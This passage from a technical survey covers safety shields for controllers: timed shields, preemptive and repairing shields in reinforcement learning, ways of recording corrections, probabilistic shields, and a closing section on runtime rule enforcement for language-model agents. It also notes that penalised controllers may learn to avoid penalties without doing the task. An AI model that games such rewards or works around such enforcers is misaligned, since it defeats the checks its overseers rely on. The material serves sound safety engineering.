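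Such a rejection can be too cautious, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because the check covers situations a shielded robot may never reach. A game-based construction can be less strict because it requires a safe reply only in the winning region.

A successful check also doesn't show that the formula expresses what the engineer wanted. The paper's simplest example is meant to keep a position from falling below zero, and its rule forbids a move below −1 when the position is below 1. This permits a move of −0.9, from 0.5 to −0.4. The rule always leaves a permitted action, but it doesn't keep the position from falling below zero.

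*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the question for Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities. It calls a shield realizable if, after any permitted history, the controller can continue to obey the shield whatever the environment does. It proves that every non-blocking shield is realizable. A shield is non-blocking if it always leaves the controller an allowed action, regardless of where the shield is placed. The lemma does not provide a way to check this condition for real-valued signals, which still requires a formula like the one above.

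Finding the value in time is a separate problem. Kim and colleagues give the optimizer a time limit, after which the shield uses any safe action that an ordinary solver finds. They list the time needed to compute a safe action as an open problem. Their proof also relies on the sensors, and a few collisions occurred in their simulations because the robot's distance readings missed some obstacles.

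### Deadlines in the specification

A controller that works in fixed time steps sends an output at every step, so its only possible error is a wrong output. When events can happen at any moment, a controller can also err by acting too early, too late or never. In *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), Bloem, Jensen and colleagues build shields for such systems from timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks. A transition can require a clock's value to be in some range and can reset clocks to zero. The system's state is its location in the automaton and the values of all clocks.

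For example, a shield might enforce the rule that a light, once on, must stay on for at least 1 and at most 5 time units. If the controller tries to switch it off after half a unit, the shield can suppress the signal. If the light has been on for 5 units and the controller has not sent a signal to switch it off, the shield must do so itself.

In a state where any further delay would leave the winning region, the shield cannot tell whether the controller is about to act. The definition of unnecessary deviation therefore makes an exception for these states, so the shield may act first even if the controller would have acted exactly on time.

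Engineers can avoid clocks by rounding time to fixed steps. Pinisetty and colleagues did this in their work on cyber-physical systems and kept the rounding error small and bounded. Counting these steps adds states to the automaton, whereas a timed automaton represents whole ranges of clock values at once.

#### Recovery with clocks

The basic timed shield has full control after the first error and does not have to return it, much like the 2015 fail-safe mode. To return control, it must determine the controller's location in the automaton and the current clock values.

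Bloem and colleagues use fault models, each consisting of two copies of the specification, one for before the error and one for after, joined by a single faulty transition. In that transition, the controller may move to a wrong location, reset a clock by mistake, fail to reset one, or swap the values of several clocks. The shield runs all the fault models in parallel and discards any that are inconsistent with the controller's later behaviour.

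Suppose the light is off and the controller sends a faulty signal. In one fault model, the controller's clock goes back to zero, while in another it keeps running. When the controller next switches the light on, the clock restarts in both models, so its value is the same in both again.

Recovery is complete when all remaining fault models agree with the shield's own copy of the specification on the location and every clock. This is stricter than the rule for Boolean shields, which can resume copying while several states are still possible. Bloem and colleagues define two guarantees, recovery in finite time and recovery within a fixed time $T$ after the error.

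Both assume that the controller makes only one error and that one of the fault models describes it, so the guarantee does not cover bursts of errors. Recovery can also be impossible. If an error changes a clock that the controller never resets, the fault models may differ forever. Covering every possible error of a given kind takes exponentially many fault models. The paper's experiments, on a simulated platoon of cars, use the basic shield, so they do not test recovery.

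The controller's own computing time can also cause a missed deadline. *Safety of Self-driving Cars*, a thesis on lane keeping, applies a shield that accounts for the time a neural network takes to produce its output. The enforcement research it builds on had ignored this time.

### Describing the safe set to the controller

A preemptive shield for real values cannot list the safe outputs one by one. It has to send a description of the set. With the predicates of Rodríguez and colleagues, the safe outputs in state $q$ under input $x$ are

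$$A(q, x) = \{\, y \mid f_c(x, y) \text{ holds for some } c \in C(q, x) \,\}$$

where $C(q, x)$ contains the combinations of predicates that keep the automaton in the winning region, and $f_c$ states that $x$ and $y$ satisfy combination $c$. In the integer example, if the previous input was 5 and the present one is 12, the description is "above 9 and at most 12". The controller can pick 10, 11 or 12 for its own reasons. If it instead sends 13 to a repairing shield that minimizes distance, the result is always 12.

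The difference matters more when the safe set has separate parts. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle by steering at least 5 degrees to either side. If the controller's output wavers between −0.1 and 0.1 degrees, a shield that picks the closest safe angle will alternate between −5 and 5 degrees. Each correction is as small as possible, but together they produce violent steering. A controller that receives both safe ranges can choose a side and keep to it.

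The description may be hard to use. How far Kim and colleagues' robot can safely move forward depends on how far it turns first, so separate limits on turning and moving would either forbid some safe actions or allow unsafe ones. The controller must accept and solve a joint constraint on both numbers, which is harder than skipping forbidden items on a list.

A timed preemptive shield gives the controller a set of safe actions, which can include waiting. Bloem and colleagues divide the clock values into zones within which the same actions are safe. In one of their examples, the permitted actions change over time from none to $a$, then to $a$ or $b$, then to $b$ alone. The shield updates the set as time passes and includes "wait" as long as waiting is safe. When a deadline arrives, the shield removes "wait", and the controller must immediately choose one of the remaining actions.

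## Blocking and replacing the actions of learned controllers

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error. In each time step, it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number called a reward. Over many steps, it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect as much reward as possible.

Unlike the fixed controllers in most of the earlier sections, a learning controller adapts to its shield, because the reward after each step depends on the action the shield let through. The choice between blocking and repair therefore affects the controller's later behaviour as well as the current step. The shield also has to work during training, when the controller tries actions to find out what they do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* reports that, in partially observable environments, this exploration is safe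 only with a shield.

### A shield before or after the learner

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to learning controllers. It described a preemptive shield, placed before the controller, and a repairing ("post-posed") shield, placed after it.

The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The controller opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out.

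To check an action, the shield needs a model of how the water level can respond. An engineer writes this model, called an abstraction, as a coarse automaton that covers everything the real tank may do. The synthesis tool combines the abstraction with the specification automaton into a safety game, which has 602 states for the tank. If the tank behaves in a way that the abstraction excludes, the game counts as won and the safety guarantee no longer holds.

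The shield's rules account for the next few seconds. An opened valve can add up to 6 litres before it may close again, so the shield blocks opening it when the level is above 93. The tank can lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4.

The repairing shield passes on every safe action and replaces any unsafe one with a fixed safe action. It needs no violation monitor, because a learning controller observes the actual water level at every step and so continues from the true state after a repair. But the construction does not limit how long the shield may keep correcting a controller that repeatedly chooses unsafe actions.

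Alshiekh and colleagues also let the controller submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe action and substitutes its own only if every action on the list is unsafe. The ranking gives a repairing shield some of the information it otherwise lacks about the controller's preferences.

### What the controller learns from a correction

After a repair, the environment has responded to a different action from the one the controller proposed. The learning algorithm can record this step in several ways, and a small calculation shows how they differ.

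Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow Q(s, a) + \alpha \big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a) \,\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the tank is at level 95 with the valve closed. The controller's estimate is 10 for "open" and 6 for "closed", so it proposes "open", but the repairing shield executes "closed". The reward is −1, the best estimate in the next state is 10, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the observed value of the step is $-1 + 0.9 \cdot 10 = 8$. The table shows the estimates after this step. Where the record includes a penalty, it is 5.

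| What the algorithm records | Estimate for "open" | Estimate for "closed" | Choice when the state recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executed action | 10 | 7 | Open |
| The proposed action | 9 | 6 | Open |
| The proposed action, with a penalty | 6.5 | 6 | Open |
| The executed action, and the proposed one with a penalty | 6.5 | 7 | Closed |
| Preemptive shield: the chosen action | 10 | 7 | Closed, the only option offered |

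If the algorithm records only the executed action, the estimate for "closed" approaches 8 but the estimate for "open" stays at 10, so the controller keeps proposing "open" except when it explores. The outdated 10 can also inflate the estimates for earlier states, because the update uses the highest estimate in the next state, even if that estimate belongs to an unsafe action.

If the algorithm records only the proposed action, the estimate for "open" falls towards 8. The controller correctly learns that proposing "open" leads to a decent result, so training does not discourage it from doing so, even though the result comes from closing the valve.

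With a penalty, a second correction reduces the estimate for "open" to 4.75, and the controller then prefers "closed". Penalizing the proposal and also crediting the executed action makes the controller prefer "closed" after a single correction.

Alshiekh and colleagues always assign the reward to the executed action. When the shield replaces a proposed action, they either punish the proposal or give it the same reward. With the second option, an optimal policy can include unsafe proposals, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions.

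If an engineer later removes the shield, a controller trained without a penalty opens the valve at level 95 and may flood the tank. A controller trained with a preemptive shield does the same, because it never tried "open" and its estimate for that action is still 10. The penalized controller avoids this mistake, but it may not have received enough corrections in other states. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield in place after training, even when the controller was trained with penalties.

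#### Does learning still converge?

A shield does not have to spoil an algorithm's guarantee of eventually finding an optimal policy. The shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on every such process also converges on this one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write its transition probabilities as

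$$T_\varphi(s, a, s') = \begin{cases} T(s, a, s') & \text{if } a \text{ is safe in } s \\ \sum_{\tilde a} \pi_r(\tilde a \mid s) \, T(s, \tilde a, s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ describes the original environment and $\pi_r(\tilde a \mid s)$ is the probability that the shield picks the replacement $\tilde a$. To the controller, proposing an unsafe action is simply another way of performing its replacement.

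The argument requires that the shield's rule for choosing replacements not change over time and that the controller be able to observe the shield's state. In the tank example, that state includes when the valve last changed. A controller that observes only the water level could not tell why the same proposal sometimes works and sometimes does not.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) nevertheless claims that shields that simply reject actions lack convergence guarantees in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy. This need not contradict the argument above, which only shows that a guarantee the algorithm already has is preserved. The paper's shield uses the policy and noisy sensor readings to compute a safer policy, based on the probability that each action is safe. This calculation is differentiable, so the algorithm can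 account for the shield's effect when it adjusts the network.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods into three groups. The first, action masking, is another name for preemptive shielding. The other two are forms of repair. Action replacement substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposed one, such as a random safe action or the output of a fail-safe controller. Action projection substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one.

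The three methods change a policy in different ways. Suppose a car's controller steers 10 degrees with probability 0.6, 5 degrees with probability 0.1 and straight ahead with probability 0.3, and only the 10-degree turn is unsafe.

| Method | Probability of 5 degrees | Probability of straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Projection | 0.7 | 0.3 |

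Masking preserves the controller's three-to-one preference for driving straight ahead over the 5-degree turn. Random replacement weakens this preference and makes the controller explore more evenly. Projection reverses it by moving all the probability of the unsafe turn to the 5-degree turn, the action at the edge of the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues found that actions at the edge often leave few safe actions for the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the controller with almost no safe actions.

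#### The benchmark

The experiments covered an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane and must hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. All methods used the same set of safe states. Krasowski and colleagues trained each configuration ten times with each of five learning algorithms. The harder quadrotor task required 200,000 training steps.

None of the shielded controllers violated safety. On average across the five algorithms, replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one earned more reward during training than masking or projection did.

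The table shows the average reward for three of the algorithms when the trained quadrotors flew. Values closer to zero are better. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is designed to learn only from actions chosen by its current policy, while TD3 can also learn from other actions. Continuous PPO outputs real numbers, and discrete PPO picks from a list. The algorithms recorded the proposed action, without a penalty.

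| Method | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Replacement, random | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Replacement, fail-safe | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

No method was best under every algorithm. Masking was the best under TD3 and the worst under continuous PPO. The differences are small compared with the variation between flights. For discrete PPO, the standard deviation is 0.16 for random replacement and 0.14 for masking.

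Two of the unshielded controllers had violation rates of 0.94 and 0.95, but the unshielded discrete PPO controller had no violations in these flights and earned as much reward as the best shielded controller in the table. A learned controller can therefore be safe in tests without a shield, but nothing guarantees this.

The results for continuous masking are weak evidence about preemptive shields in general, because only the discrete algorithms used an actual list of safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues found no method for masking real-valued actions in the literature they surveyed, so they rescaled the whole range of actions to fit inside the safe range. If actions run from −10 to 10 and the safe range is −2 to 2, a choice of 5 becomes 1, and a choice of 1 becomes 0.2 even though it was already safe. A preemptive shield in the sense used so far would leave the choice of 1 unchanged. The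 rescaling also requires both ranges to have the same centre, which can exclude many safe actions.

Earlier comparisons also gave mixed results. Krasowski and colleagues cite one study, by Brosowsky and colleagues, in which masking converged slightly faster than projection, and another, by Wang, in which projection reached the goal more often. Wang's masked controller had only three actions, which may explain why it reached the goal less often. In the cruise-control experiment from the section on deviation, a controller trained with a preemptive shield had a much lower cost than any version with a repairing shield.

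#### The effect of the record

How the algorithm records a correction can matter more than the choice between blocking and repair. The next table gives results for random replacement on the quadrotor. The figures in brackets are the share of steps in which the shield intervened.

| What the algorithm records | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
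| The proposed action, with a penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| The executed action | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) |
| The executed action, and the proposed one with a penalty | −0.36 (41%) | −0.38 (32%) | −0.21 (6%) |

When a controller trained with PPO learns only from executed actions, the shield ends up controlling the quadrotor most of the time. PPO assumes that its current policy chose the recorded actions, and a random replacement breaks this assumption. TD3 does not rely on that assumption, and the same record gave it the highest reward of the four records. The choice of record made almost no difference for soft actor-critic, which can also learn from other sources' actions, and the shield intervened in 5% of steps with every record.

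Krasowski and colleagues recommend using a penalty where possible, and recording the executed action only with algorithms like TD3. They warn that a penalty needs tuning and can have unintended effects, such as the controller learning to avoid the penalty without doing the task. Alshiekh and colleagues had earlier found a case where a penalty did not help. Their robot had to visit two regions of a grid while another robot circled in the middle, and only the version that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best route.

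Replacement also has practical advantages. It needs only one safe action, whereas masking a list of actions requires checking each one. Projection requires solving an optimization problem at each step, and in the benchmark, small numerical errors sometimes left the solver without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineer already has a suitable formulation.

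### Learning with and without a shield

Because a shield removes unsafe experiences, it could speed up learning or deprive the controller of useful information. Alshiekh and colleagues found faster learning in most of their tests. In the tank, shielded and unshielded controllers both reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones reached it much sooner. A simulated car learned faster with a shield and never hit a wall, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game *Seaquest*, a shield that made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out did not change the score.

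*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reports newer experiments with a simulated delivery drone. In one, a second drone may try to collide with it, and a preemptive shield guarantees that no collision happens whatever the second drone does. The shielded controller never violated safety and needed only a fraction of the unshielded controller's training time. The unshielded controller eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but it violated safety many times while learning.

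The comparison covers only preemptive shields and no shield, with five training runs for each. It does not include a repairing shield, so it does not show whether blocking is better than repair. The survey does give advice on choosing between them. A preemptive shield is easy to attach if the learning algorithm has a version that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as PPO and deep Q-learning do. Otherwise a repairing shield is usually easier, but it can slow exploration and break the link between an action and its reward.

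To restore that link, the survey recommends crediting the reward to the action that the shield chose. In the quadrotor benchmark, doing this with PPO led to interventions in more than 80% of steps. The survey's experiments do not test the recommendation, because they use PPO with a preemptive shield, where the action the agent chooses is the one executed. The recommendation is safer to follow with algorithms such as TD3.

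According to the survey, a preemptive shield can also guarantee a liveness property if the controller picks a random action with some small probability in every step. The shield keeps the system out of states from which the goal is unreachable, as in the work of Georgescu and colleagues, so the controller will eventually reach the goal. A trained controller that no longer explores would lose this guarantee.

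### Shields that accept some risk

A shield that must guarantee safety absolutely can be too restrictive to be useful. In the survey's second drone experiment, wind displaces the drone with a probability of 5%, so a shield that assumes the worst has to rule out every route on which wind could push the drone into a building. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore developed shields that use the probability of harm in a Markov decision process instead of assuming the worst.

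Such a shield looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Let $m_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s$ within $h$ steps, assuming that the controller acts as safely as possible. It is 1 if $s$ is unsafe. For every other state, $m_0(s) = 0$ and

$$m_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s, a, s') \, m_{h-1}(s')$$

where $P(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The shield allows an action if the sum for that action is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, it allows only actions after which the controller can avoid every unsafe state for the rest of the horizon.

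The horizon has to be finite because small risks add up. A drone with a 0.1% chance of crashing in each step has a 63% chance of crashing within a thousand steps, and it will almost certainly crash if it flies forever. An engineer might set the horizon to the length of a mission or the life of the battery.

#### What the threshold does not guarantee

The threshold limits the risk of each action but not the risk of the whole run. The survey by Könighofer and colleagues illustrates this with a four-step process. In every step, action A carries no risk, while action B leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1. The engineer wants the total risk over all steps to be at most 0.1.

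Action B passes the test at every step, because a controller that takes B once and A afterwards has a total risk of exactly 0.1. But the shield repeats the test at each step without counting the risk from earlier steps. A controller that always takes B therefore violates safety with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 0.34, although the shield approved each of its actions.

A shield could instead track how much risk the controller has already taken and allow B only once. According to the survey, such shields are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, since they forbid actions over earlier risks that did no harm. Forbidding B altogether works in this example, but in general it can leave the controller with no permitted action even when a safe policy exists.

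A probabilistic shield may also end up blocking every available action. Suppose the risk limit is $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and an action has a 5% chance of leading to a state where every option carries a 50% risk. The total risk is 2.5%, so the shield allows the action. If the drone reaches that state, every option exceeds the limit. An absolute shield cannot run out of actions in this way, but a probabilistic one needs a fallback, such as landing, braking or choosing the least risky action, and the fallback may fail.

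In return, the controller gets more freedom. In the experiment with wind, the survey used a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations during training. With a threshold of 0, the drone took a long detour around a building. With 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept a little more distance from them than the unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and ended with a higher reward at these two thresholds than with a threshold of 0 or no shield.

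An engineer can also change the threshold during training, for example by relaxing it as the controller improves. The survey describes this as an advantage, but it conflicts with the convergence argument, which requires the shield's restrictions to stay the same over time.

All of these calculations depend on the model's probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses learning the model, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) addresses the safety guarantee. Model size is also a limit, because real applications may need far more than the billions of states that methods cited in the survey can handle.

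### Rules for language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions, such as running code or sending a payment, and other software carries them out. Engineers cannot list everything such an agent may do or model every system it can reach, so rules for these agents tend to concern individual actions.

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for writing such rules and enforcing them at run time. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent starts a financial transaction and the amount exceeds a limit, a rule could require a user to confirm the transaction before it goes through. A rule can also make the agent examine its own behaviour. The developers implemented the language for agents that execute code, control robots or drive cars.

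These responses give different degrees of protection. Asking the user suspends the action, as a blocking shield does, and lets a person decide. Self-examination leaves the decision to the language model that proposed the action, so the rule can ensure that the examination takes place but not that the model reaches the right conclusion.

An enforcer could also substitute another action, as a repairing shield does, or reject the action and prompt the model for another. The second option resembles the ranked lists of Alshiekh and colleagues, except that the model proposes each alternative only after the enforcer has rejected the previous action. If the model keeps proposing forbidden actions, the enforcer must eventually stop it or choose an action for it.

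#### When checking the next action is enough

None of the three parts of an *AgentSpec* rule describes how the environment may respond to an action. An engineer therefore cannot compute a winning region from the rules alone, and a rule by itself checks only the next action. The resulting guarantee can be weaker than a shield's, though for some specifications the two are equally strong.

Suppose an agent may spend at most 1,000 euros in total without a user's approval. Refusing a payment never breaks this limit, so every safe state belongs to the winning region, as with the traffic light. An enforcer that refuses any payment that would take the total over the limit gives the same guarantee as a shield, provided it recognizes every payment and reads the amounts correctly. It has to remember the total, because a rule that only compared each payment with the limit would let through ten payments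 of 900 euros.

The check fails when doing nothing can also break a rule. Suppose an agent may open a company's database to outside access but must close it again within three steps, and closing it requires a reply from another system. Opening the database breaks no rule at that moment, but if the reply can take longer than three steps, the agent can then no longer be sure of closing it in time. This situation corresponds to state $r_1$ in the small automaton from the background section.

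To prevent this, an enforcer would have to forbid the opening itself. It would need an abstraction, like the one for the water tank, that specifies how long the reply can take and which actions are possible in the meantime. The abstraction could leave out almost everything else about the agent and the company. An engineer could then solve a safety game to produce an enforcer with a shield's guarantee for this one rule, as long as the other system behaves as the abstraction describes.

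Asking a person for confirmation raises the same question. An agent making a payment can usually wait for an answer, but the traffic around a car keeps moving while the car waits. A rule that requires confirmation at a junction must therefore also specify a safe action for the car to take until the answer arrives.
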